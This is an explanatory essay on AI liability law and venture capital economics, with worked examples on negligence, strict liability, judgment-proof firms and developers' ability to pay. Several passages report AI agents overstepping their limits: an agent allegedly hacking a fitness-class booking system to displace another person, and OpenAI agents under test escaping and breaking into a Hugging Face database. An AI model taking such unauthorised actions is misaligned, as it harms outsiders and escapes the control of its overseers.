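# Can liability deter AI risk when venture portfolios are built to absorb lawsuits?

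## What is liability meant to do, and how do venture funds make money?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Lawyers call it an ex post rule because it takes effect after the harm; ex ante regulation, such as a licence or a mandatory safety test, applies beforehand. Liability compensates victims and also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents should want fewer of them. How strongly liability deters companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) may depend on who owns them. Venture capital funds own large parts of many AI startups. Such a fund buys stakes in many young companies, expects most of them to disappoint, and can lose no more on any one than it invested.

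In September 2026, two American officials argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules for AI (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI companies "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI czar" until March and now heads the president's council of science and technology advisers, had made a similar case on social media the weekend before. He wrote that AI companies should "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability" (quoted in Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*).

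That summary fits Sacks more closely than Bessent, who mainly warned against letting the companies escape liability. Both were reacting to an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Sacks took this as a request to suspend antitrust law. Bessent called it a request for a liability exemption, but an antitrust waiver lets rivals talk to each other without affecting an injured person's claim. Bessent's description fits OpenAI better because, as Bracken notes, OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI.

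Lawyers doubted that existing law was adequate. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a system without being told to. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or on how careful its developer has to be. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but denied that this was an argument against regulating them. He is right that a country can have both, as most do for cars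 and medicines. Sacks's argument also depends on liability deterring well enough on its own.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that books medical appointments. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the agent will break into a clinic's records and do $10 million of damage. The company's expected damages, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, are $1 million a year. The company can buy up to three safeguards, each used in addition to the ones before it.

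| Safeguard added | Yearly cost | Chance of accident afterwards | Expected damages afterwards | Saving in expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | $1,000,000 | – |
| Testing before release | $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Live monitoring | $200,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Second monitoring team | $250,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A company that has to pay for the damage will buy the testing and the live monitoring, because each saves more than it costs, but not the second team. If the company spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)*, and the harm is *H*, the company picks the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)H*. That sum is also the total cost of accidents and prevention to society, so the best choice for the company is also the best choice for society. Without liability, the company pays only *x*, so it spends nothing on care.

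The coincidence ends if victims recover only half of their losses on average, because some never learn what harmed them and others cannot prove it. Live monitoring then saves the company $150,000 but costs $200,000, so the company drops it. The same thing happens if the company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court could order.

Under negligence, a company pays for the harm it causes only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In the example, the company adopts the same safeguards under both rules, provided a court would set the standard of care at testing plus live monitoring. Even with those safeguards, there is a 2 percent chance of a $10 million accident each year, and the clinic bears that loss under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability.

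The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether the company should sell the agent at all. Say the agent earns $400,000 a year before the cost of safeguards and damages. Under negligence, the company spends $300,000 on care, keeps $100,000 and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $200,000 in damages, so it would lose $100,000 a year and does better to withdraw the product. The difference between the two rules grows with the share of risk that care cannot remove. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that negligence is the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate harm to third parties.

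American courts reserve strict liability for special cases, such as activities the law classes as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development with the standard examples, a neighbour's pet tiger and a dynamite blast that throws rubble at a passer-by. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to reject the comparison as long as they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what normal care is. Calo nonetheless thinks negligence liability can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, by contrast, thinks the unsettled norms make it premature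 to rely on existing tort law for AI, according to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

The amount of damages matters as much as the liability rule. Compensatory damages equal the victim's loss, the *H* of the formula. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. Economists defend them partly because some harm never reaches the courts. If victims can trace only half of accidents to the company, doubling the award in those cases makes the company's expected payment equal the full loss.

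### The law that applies to AI harm

Congress has passed no general statute on who pays for AI harm, so someone hurt by an AI system in the United States relies mostly on state law. This includes negligence, which is part of tort law (the general law of civil wrongs), and product liability, which covers defective goods. Lawyers often describe product liability as strict, meaning that the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. But when a design is faulty, many courts consider much the same factors as in a negligence case, especially whether the maker could have built something safer at a reasonable cost.

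Members of Congress put forward two AI liability proposals in the autumn of 2026, one based on negligence and the other on strict liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills, which is a negligence standard. Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the CLAIM Act, would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

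The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, as Constantin explained in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). A victim does not have to show that the maker was careless, but must show that the software was defective.

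### Customers and outsiders

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. Axios describes the episode as low-stakes and a glimpse of what is coming. The man was a customer of an AI company, but the person who lost the place had no connection to the company.

Customers have some protection even without a court. They can read reviews, bargain over terms or take their business elsewhere, and a company that keeps hurting them will lose sales. Outsiders can do none of this. Economists call a loss that falls on somebody outside the transaction an externality, and unless a regulator steps in, liability is about the only way to make the company pay for it. Sacks argued, in Constantin's summary, that product liability and market pressure already discipline the AI companies. Market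 pressure is a fair answer for customers, but it does little for outsiders, who suffered most of the harms that alarmed officials in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test escaped and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bessent called that the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). Trahan's draft is aimed at this gap. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

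### How a venture fund earns its return

A venture capital fund is a partnership with a fixed life. Its money comes from passive limited partners, mostly pension funds, university endowments, insurance companies and rich individuals. The venture capital firm is the general partner. It chooses the startups, usually has a role on their boards, and bargains for a veto over some major decisions. According to Pollman's *Adventure Capital*, a legal history of the industry, a fund typically runs for 10 to 12 years and the firm collects an annual management fee plus a percentage of the profits. The investors can cash out only at an exit, when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. A business that would grow steadily for thirty years is therefore of little use to the fund.

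A business that merely does well is not enough for a venture fund. Venture returns follow what investors call a power law, in which one or two companies earn most of a fund's profit and most of the others return little or nothing. American Research and Development, a Boston firm founded in 1946, is an early example. Over a quarter of a century, most of its gains came from one investment, in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Pollman cites, says the best investment in a successful fund returns at least as much as all the others combined.

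A hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of twenty startups, $100 million in all. Ten fail completely. Six return only the $5 million invested in each, for a total of $30 million. Three return three times the investment, for a total of $45 million, and one returns fifty times the investment, or $250 million. The fund receives $325 million altogether. If the firm takes 20 percent of the profits, a common share, it earns $45 million on top of its fees. Without the largest success, the fund would have turned $100 million into $75 million, leaving no profit to share. Nobody knows in advance which company will succeed on that scale, so the firm wants every company in the portfolio to have a chance of becoming enormous, and it accepts a high rate of failure. Many real funds never have such a success. Pollman notes that the top quarter of funds has typically beaten the bottom quarter by a wide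 margin.

American law helped build this model. In 1979 the Department of Labor changed a rule on pension investments so that managers could cite diversification as evidence of prudence. They could then put some pension money into venture funds even if some of the companies in those funds failed. Yearly commitments to venture funds rose from $100–200 million in the 1970s to more than $4 billion in the 1980s. Pension law thus lets an investor judge a startup as part of a portfolio, while a court hearing an injury claim considers one company and one victim.

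Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If one of the twenty startups harms somebody and a court orders it to pay $50 million, the victim can claim against everything the startup owns and, as a creditor, ranks ahead of the shareholders. The fund loses the $5 million it invested, as it would if the startup had run out of customers, but its other money is safe. More generally, Pollman writes that an investor cannot lose more than the stake but can gain a hundred times the stake or more.

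That arithmetic describes small AI startups best. Bessent and Sacks had in mind frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have far more money to pay a judgment and a far more valuable business to lose. Both kinds of company can be defendants in the same lawsuit, because a startup often builds its agent on a frontier developer's model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host or deploy the model when their choices contribute to the harm. If courts follow Lior, a victim of a startup's agent can often collect from a rich defendant. If courts blame the startup, or if it used a free open model and has no paying relationship with the model's developer, the victim may have only the startup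 to sue.

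## When is an AI company unable to pay for the harm it causes?

A startup that owns $5 million loses $5 million whether a court orders it to pay $6 million or $600 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this affects the care a company takes. In its example, someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Such people expect to pay less than the harm they expect to cause, so they take too little care. They also take up activities that do more harm than good. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only what it owns.

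### The asset threshold

In the formula from the previous section, the socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company under strict liability whose assets *y* are smaller than *H* minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It can lose no more than *y*, so every reduction in the probability of harm is worth less to it than to society. Shavell proved that such a company takes no care if its assets are low enough, and that above this point its care rises with its assets.

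If the company with the appointment-booking agent has only $5 million in assets, it drops the live monitoring, just as it did when victims recovered only half of their losses. If it has $1.5 million, it drops the testing as well.

The liability rule affects how large a company's assets must be before it has a financial reason to take care. Suppose an AI product has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million safety programme would cut that chance to 2 percent. The programme is worth having, since it reduces expected harm from $10 million to $2 million. Under strict liability, a company with assets of *y* expects to lose 0.10*y* without the programme and $3 million + 0.02*y* with it. The programme is therefore cheaper only if the company's assets exceed $37.5 million. Under negligence, a company that runs the programme owes nothing even if an accident happens. It compares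 the $3 million cost with an expected loss of 0.10*y*, so it runs the programme if its assets exceed $30 million.

| Company's assets | Expected cost without the programme, either rule | Expected cost with it, strict liability | Expected cost with it, negligence | Does the company take care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $2.0m | $3.4m | $3.0m | Under neither rule |
| $35m | $3.5m | $3.7m | $3.0m | Only under negligence |
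| $50m | $5.0m | $4.0m | $3.0m | Under both |
| $100m | $10.0m | $5.0m | $3.0m | Under both |

A negligence rule gives companies a reason to take care at lower asset levels because proper care frees them from liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. For the company with $35 million, the programme reduces the expected loss by $3.5 million under negligence but only $2.8 million under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts recognizing proper care, and the standard of care for AI is still unsettled. If a careful company expects courts to find it negligent after half of its accidents, the asset threshold under negligence rises from $30 million to about $33 million.

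A company with $40 million would leave its victims $60 million short and would still run the programme under either rule. So a company can be judgment-proof and still take proper care, at least when care is a single yes-or-no decision. Under strict liability, such a company's decision depends on its assets and on the cost of care divided by the resulting reduction in the probability of harm, but not on the size of the harm. If the possible harm grew from $100 million to $10 billion, society would want much more care, but the company with $40 million would make the same choice.

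Even a very rich company can therefore fall below the threshold when care is expensive and the risk is small. Suppose delaying a new model would cost a frontier developer $2 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The delay would prevent $5 billion in expected harm to society, but the developer would gain from it only if it had more than $400 billion to lose under strict liability, or more than $200 billion under negligence.

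Low assets also distort a company's decision whether to sell a product at all. The company with $20 million skips the safety programme and expects to lose $2 million to liability. It will therefore sell a product that earns $3 million, even though the product's expected harm is $10 million. Such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

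### When care and lawsuits cost money

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but no money, such as watching the road while driving. AI companies mostly have to spend money on care, such as safety staff and computing time. The economist Beard changed this assumption in 1990, and *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simpler version of the result. A company with wealth *y* that spends *x* on care has only *y – x* left for its victims, so it minimizes *x + p(x)(y – x)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. If an accident would bankrupt the company, each dollar it spends on care is a dollar its victims would otherwise have taken. Care therefore costs the company slightly less than its price, and some companies will buy more of it than is best for society.

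In the example, the company has already spent $3 million on the programme, so it cannot lose that money in an accident. This lowers the threshold under strict liability from $37.5 million to $36.75 million and leaves the threshold under negligence at $30 million. The change is small because accidents are rare once the programme is running. With a 2 percent chance of an accident, the discount on the last dollar of care is 2 cents, compared with 50 cents if the chance were still 50 percent. Beard's correction therefore does little to restore the incentive to prevent rare disasters.

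When care costs money, the case for negligence over strict liability for poor defendants is weaker than Shavell's paper suggests. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability then produces more care than negligence. Miceli and Segerson found that negligence still leads to the right amount of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. The two results may be compatible, since the extra care under strict liability can be excessive.

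Legal costs further reduce what victims can recover. Miceli and Segerson assume that the company pays its own lawyers before the victim receives anything, so a victim will sue only if the money left exceeds the victim's own legal costs. Suppose a startup has $3 million, its defence would cost $2 million and the victim's case would cost $1.5 million. The victim could collect at most $1 million and would lose money by suing, so the startup has no reason to expect a suit from this victim. Many victims can make a suit worthwhile by sharing the cost of one case, but a person with a single moderate loss usually can't.

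### Keeping assets out of reach

A company can also limit how much it could lose in a lawsuit. In *The Death of Liability* (1996), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that companies could avoid paying court judgments by borrowing against their property and by splitting into separate legal entities, so that the entity causing the harm owns very little.

Borrowing can shield a company's assets from victims because, in bankruptcy, a secured lender has first claim on the property that backs the loan and ranks ahead of an injured person. A company with $50 million of equipment and no debts would run the safety programme under either liability rule. If it borrows $40 million against the equipment and pays the money out to its shareholders, victims can reach only $10 million, and the programme is no longer worth its cost to the company. Courts can reverse some of these payouts if they leave the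 company insolvent, but they have much less reason to interfere if the company borrowed to buy the equipment in the first place.

In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2008) modelled an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a business that may injure bystanders. The entrepreneur chooses secured debt to shield assets from victims, and borrows more than is good for society. But for the same amount raised, secured debt leads the entrepreneur to take more care than unsecured debt or selling shares to outsiders would. This is probably because a lender who is sure of repayment asks for less in return, which leaves the owner with more to lose in an accident. Letting victims collect before secured lenders stops the excessive borrowing but weakens the incentive to take care, so Che and Spier prefer to limit the lenders' priority without abolishing it. Venture capitalists are outside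 shareholders, so by this reasoning a founder who has sold most of the company to them has less reason to take care than one who raised the same sum through secured debt.

The best-known evidence that companies restructure to avoid liability comes from American industry in the 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease long afterwards. When the damages are large and the illness appears late, a big company gains by handing the dangerous step of production to a small separate company, which may have closed by the time anybody sues. Ringleb and Wiggins ran a regression on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

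This evidence is indirect. The regression covers new small firms, and a new firm in a dangerous trade may have formed for reasons unrelated to a larger company's wish to avoid lawsuits. Workplace and environmental regulation also tightened in the 1970s, which could have changed the number of small firms.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of toxic pollution, finds more mixed results. It compares accidental releases across American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. States with bad pollution records may be more likely to pass such laws, so a simple comparison can make the laws look useless or harmful. After adjusting for this, the study finds that strict liability reduces both the number and the severity of releases. The effect varies with firm size. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes,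 but their number has not necessarily grown. Liability therefore deterred polluters overall, but some of the danger may have moved to the firms least able to pay for the harm.

Small AI startups could play the same role by taking on the riskiest uses of a larger developer's model. A hacked database usually comes to light much sooner than the occupational diseases in Ringleb and Wiggins' study, so their victims could sue earlier. But a startup that lives on its investors' cash may have spent it before the court rules. If it has enough money for eighteen months and the case takes three years, the victim may collect nothing, even though the startup could have paid in full on the day of the accident.

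### Which developers could pay $20 billion?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether each of the leading developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

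According to Trout's figures from mid-2025, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets (what a company owns minus what it owes) of hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would ruin any of them. He expected the same judgment to bankrupt most of the startups, including Mistral, Cohere and Scale AI. He thought Anthropic, with yearly revenue of about $2 billion, might survive by raising more money. OpenAI probably lacked the cash but might also find new investors. xAI had little revenue, but Trout considered it safer than the other startups because it had a valuable supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

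That last judgment is too generous because, under limited liability, a victim of xAI had no general claim on Musk's personal fortune. He could have chosen either to pay to save the company or to let it fail.

The results look very different at the end of 2026, above all for Anthropic. Its stock-market prospectus showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). At the end of June, only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic's public offering in November raised $81 billion, of which about $79 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). A $20 billion judgment would take about a tenth of the cash, investments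 and offering proceeds combined, so Anthropic now passes Trout's test easily.

OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because it has not published its accounts. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing when investors valued it at $852 billion, CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It had raised $122 billion in March, but how much of that remains is not public. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. That $21 billion gap is slightly more than the judgment in Trout's test, so OpenAI has already financed a shortfall of that size. It could probably do so again, though investors may be less willing to fund damages for a past accident than to fund growth.

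| Developer | Mid-2025, according to Trout | Late 2026 | Could it pay $20 billion now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets of hundreds of billions each | Google held more cash than Anthropic in June | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2bn a year, valued at about $60bn | $122bn in cash and short-term investments, then an $81bn share offering | Yes |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7bn in 2024, valued at $300bn | Valued at $852bn, no public accounts | Probably |
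| xAI | Revenue of $100m a year, valued at $80bn | Part of SpaceX, which raised about $75bn in June | Yes, if SpaceX itself is liable or chooses to pay |
| Cohere, Mistral | Revenue of about $100m and $30m a year | No comparable public accounts | Very unlikely |

$20 billion was two hundred years of Cohere's revenue at the 2025 rate. Even if such companies have since grown several times over, they would still fail the test. Most AI startups are smaller still, and many would fail at $20 million.

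Anthropic's position is also less secure than its cash suggests. Ortutay reports that it has signed leases and other deals that require it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put its third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, which would have to grow substantially to cover the commitments. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of them by value, even if it has no use for the computers.

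If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim alongside its victims. Suppose it had $50 billion left, suppliers were owed $200 billion after reselling what capacity they could, and a court had awarded victims $20 billion. If no creditor had priority, each would receive about 23 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $4.5 billion. A serious AI disaster could cause this by frightening away customers and investors just as the claims came in. Trout made a similar point about the startups in 2025, when he predicted that they would end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

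### Valuation and collectable assets

Anthropic's November offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, but a victim could not collect anything like that amount. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Investors in the offering bought only about 5 percent of the company, and the price they paid set the value of the other 95 percent. That price mostly reflects profits that investors expect Anthropic to make. If an accident destroys those expectations, most of the value disappears before a court can award it to anyone.

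Any assets that remain may be hard to sell. Trout notes that AI startups consist largely of algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff. These tend to lose much of their value when a company fails, and the staff can leave for a rival because California does not enforce agreements that forbid it. Much of the equipment they use belongs to other companies. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in one quarter. Anthropic spent $482 million in the first half of 2026. Dina also reports that OpenAI had no debt, which helps victims because no lender would collect before them.

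Anthropic's financing shows how a company's asscan end up out of victims' reach without any plan to avoid lawsuits. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, June 2026) describes a reported arrangement to keep about $36 billion of chips off the company's balance sheet. A separate entity would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, so people harmed by Anthropic could not ordinarily seize them. Tully reports that Anthropic is also starting to buy some chips itself. Creditors could seize those chips unless Anthropic had pledged them to a lender.

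A high valuation can still help a victim if the business survives the accident. If a startup has $5 million in the bank and faces a $50 million judgment, but its business is worth $200 million, investors could put in the $50 million to keep the business. The victim may then be paid in full, but that depends on customers staying and on somebody being willing to invest.

A company's valuation matters more for deterrence than for compensation, because shareholders care about losing the whole value of their stake, not only the company's cash. Trout criticizes the judgment-proof model on these grounds, since it leaves out future profits and anything else a company's leaders would hate to lose. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He had earlier treated inability to pay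 as the industry's main problem, but by 2025 he thought other pressures on the leading developers, especially the race for market share, were at least as important.

In the imaginary example, a $2 billion delay halves a 1 percent risk of disaster. Under strict liability, a developer with $200 billion in cash would not find the delay worthwhile if cash were all it could lose, because its expected losses would fall by only $1 billion. If the disaster would wipe out shareholders' $1.5 trillion in stock, the delay saves them an expected $7.5 billion, and they should want it. But if waiting adds one percentage point to the chance that a rival takes the whole market, it also costs them an expected $15 billion, and they should want an immediate release. A small startup has less to lose in a disaster, and its shareholders may already expect it to fail.

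## Does holding many startups weaken the threat of a lawsuit?

Holding many startups makes an investor's losses more predictable, but not smaller on average. Diversification therefore doesn't explain why a venture fund that expects most of its startups to fail may seem hard to deter with a lawsuit.

Before it buys any safeguards, the company with the appointment-booking agent has a 10 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of damage. Its sole owner has an expected loss of $1 million a year, but in any one year loses either nothing or $10 million. An investor who owns a twentieth of each of twenty such companies has the same expected loss. In most years one, two or three of the twenty will have an accident, and each accident will cost the investor $500,000. Testing at all twenty companies would cost this investor $100,000 and save $500,000 in expected damages, the same as testing at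 one company would for its sole owner.

The formula *x + p(x)H* describes the investor with twenty stakes better than the sole owner, because it assumes that a company cares only about its average loss. A founder whose savings are all in one company might fear a $10 million judgment enough to hire the second monitoring team, even though that team costs more than it saves. Diversified investors have no reason for this extra caution. That is good if courts make companies pay in full, but if liability is too weak for some other reason, the extra caution would have partly made up for it.

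So deterrence may have worked even if an investor pays a judgment easily. A company that buys both of the worthwhile safeguards will still have an accident about once in fifty years and then owe $10 million. To judge whether liability worked, we need to know what care the company took before the accident.

Investors can also be calm about lawsuits for reasons unrelated to their portfolios. In October 2023, Axios' *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* reported that several venture capitalists were unworried by copyright suits against AI developers they had backed, mainly because they thought the law allowed training on protected works and expected to win. One was reassured that big technology companies had also invested, and assumed their lawyers had checked. Diversification would have given these investors little protection anyway, since a ruling against training on protected works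 could hurt every model developer in a portfolio at once. Similarly, a flaw in one frontier model could hurt all the startups that build on it.

### When the owners pay less than the harm

Limited liability weakens the threat of a lawsuit because it applies to each startup separately. Suppose the twenty startups in the earlier hypothetical fund were departments of one corporation worth $325 million. If a failed department did $50 million of harm, the victim could collect from the successful departments' earnings. When they are separate companies, the failed startup has nothing to pay with, and the fund keeps the $250 million from its winner. Plaintiffs do still sometimes sue venture firms over the firms' own conduct, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* describes.

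How much this distorts decisions about safety depends on when the harm can happen. Suppose a startup has a 5 percent chance of being worth $5 billion and will otherwise be worthless and unable to pay anybody. Its product has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 million of harm, and a $5 million safety programme would cut that chance to 2 percent.

If the harm can happen whether or not the startup succeeds, the programme reduces expected harm by 8 percent of $200 million, or $16 million, so society should want it. But the owners will pay damages only if the startup succeeds, which happens one time in twenty. The programme therefore saves them only $0.8 million in expected damages, so they skip it.

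The result changes if only a successful startup can cause the harm, perhaps because a product with few users has few chances to hurt anyone. The programme then prevents $16 million of expected harm in one case out of twenty, so it is worth only $0.8 million to society. It is worth the same to the owners, since a $5 billion company can pay $200 million in full. Skipping the programme is the right decision. A fund with twenty such startups would therefore have the correct incentives, though it might look reckless because none of them spends anything on safety.

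Now suppose a successful startup could do $20 billion of harm, and a programme that reduces the risk by the same amount costs $50 million. The programme would save society an expected $80 million. The owners cannot lose more than the $5 billion the company is worth, so it would save them only $20 million, and they would skip it even though it is worth its cost to society.

| When harm can happen | Size of harm | Cost of care | Saving to society | Saving to owners | Do the owners decide correctly? |
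|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether or not the startup succeeds | $200m | $5m | $16m | $0.8m | No, they skip care worth having |
| Only if it succeeds | $200m | $5m | $0.8m | $0.8m | Yes, the care costs too much |
| Only if it succeeds | $20bn | $50m | $80m | $20m | No, they skip care worth having |

None of these figures depends on how many other startups the owners hold. Both mistakes come from Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

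Different AI products resemble different rows. A booking agent used by three clinics can harm only those clinics' patients, so the harm it could do grows roughly with its sales. A program that breaks into computer systems might do as much damage with ten users as with ten million. Frontier developers are closest to the bottom row, because they can pay for ordinary accidents but perhaps not for the worst ones.

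The owners' incentives improve once they know the startup is succeeding. When the company is clearly worth $5 billion, the $5 million programme saves them the full $16 million, so they should buy it. Venture investors also get regular chances to insist on it, because they usually provide only enough money for twelve to twenty-four months at a time (Broughman and Wansley, 2023, *Risk-Seeking Governance*).

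By then the fund is no longer very diversified either. In the earlier example, one company accounts for $250 million of the fund's $325 million. If a lawsuit cut the value of that stake by $50 million, the venture firm's share of the profits would fall from $45 million to $35 million. A judgment against one of the ten failures would cost the firm nothing. Venture investors therefore have good reason to make their winner safer, but little reason to pay for safety at twenty startups before they know which one will win. Some precautions cannot wait that long. For example, a company can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded, although it can add monitoring to its own service later.

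### Why venture investors push founders towards risk

Broughman and Wansley, two law professors, think venture capitalists want more risk than founders do and have to talk the founders into taking it. Economists long described venture capitalists as monitors, who join a startup's board to make sure the founders work hard and don't waste money. Broughman and Wansley think this description gets the investors' attitude to risk backwards.

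The argument starts from the power law in venture returns. In data from one large backer of venture funds, about 6 percent of investments produced about 60 percent of the returns. The best investment in a successful fund returned about twenty times the money invested, and the best in a top fund about seventy times. The top funds also had more investments that lost money. Fund managers' pay further encourages risk, since they share in a fund's profits but not its losses.

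Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company. In Broughman and Wansley's worked example, a startup that needs $20 million can follow a cautious strategy or a bold one. Under the cautious strategy, it ends up worth between $12 million and $75 million, with an average of $33 million. Under the bold strategy, it ends up worthless half the time and otherwise worth $50 million or $150 million, with an average of $50 million. Investors with many stakes prefer the bold strategy. The founder's share under that strategy is worth $30 million on average, but the example's risk-averse founder would trade it for a guaranteed $12.75 million.

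Investors can make the gamble more attractive by letting the founder sell some shares early. If the founder can sell $2 million of stock when the business is going well, the same gamble is worth about $15.2 million to them, although the average payout is still $30 million. Investors can also promise to keep the founder in charge or to arrange a new job if the startup fails. These promises are rarely in the contract, so founders rely on the investor's reputation for being "founder-friendly".

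The example leaves out injured bystanders, so suppose the cautious strategy harms nobody, while the bold one has a 50 percent chance of doing $40 million of harm whether or not the startup succeeds. The bold strategy then adds $17 million to the startup's average value and $20 million to expected harm, so society loses $3 million on average. But the startup can pay only in the half of cases where it is worth something, so its owners expect to pay $10 million and still gain $7 million.

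This applies only when a bold strategy endangers others, and many bold strategies don't. A startup can stake everything on an untested way of training models and just go bankrupt if it doesn't work. Some of the strategies Broughman and Wansley discuss, such as expanding while losing money on every sale, mainly endanger the investors themselves. Venture investors want a wide range of commercial results, but they gain nothing from an accident itself.

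### How strong is the evidence?

The clearest case of investors choosing risk is Good Technology, a maker of security software for mobile devices. In 2015 it was running short of cash and received an offer of $825 million. The board rejected the offer, hoping a stock-market listing would value the company more highly. After a bad quarter, one of the venture capitalists on the board refused to sell for less than $1.5 billion. The company sold for $425 million that September. The venture investors had a right to be paid first, so ordinary shareholders received only $40 million. They sued, and the judge found evidence that the directors' own financial interests made them more willing to take risks than they should have been. The parties then settled for $52 million.

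The chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, but a board member from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz told him to hire five times as many. Zenefits later got into trouble for letting people sell insurance without a licence.

Both cases fit the theory, but Broughman and Wansley chose them partly for that reason. They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot observe the advice investors give in private. Good Technology's gamble hurt its own shareholders, not the public.

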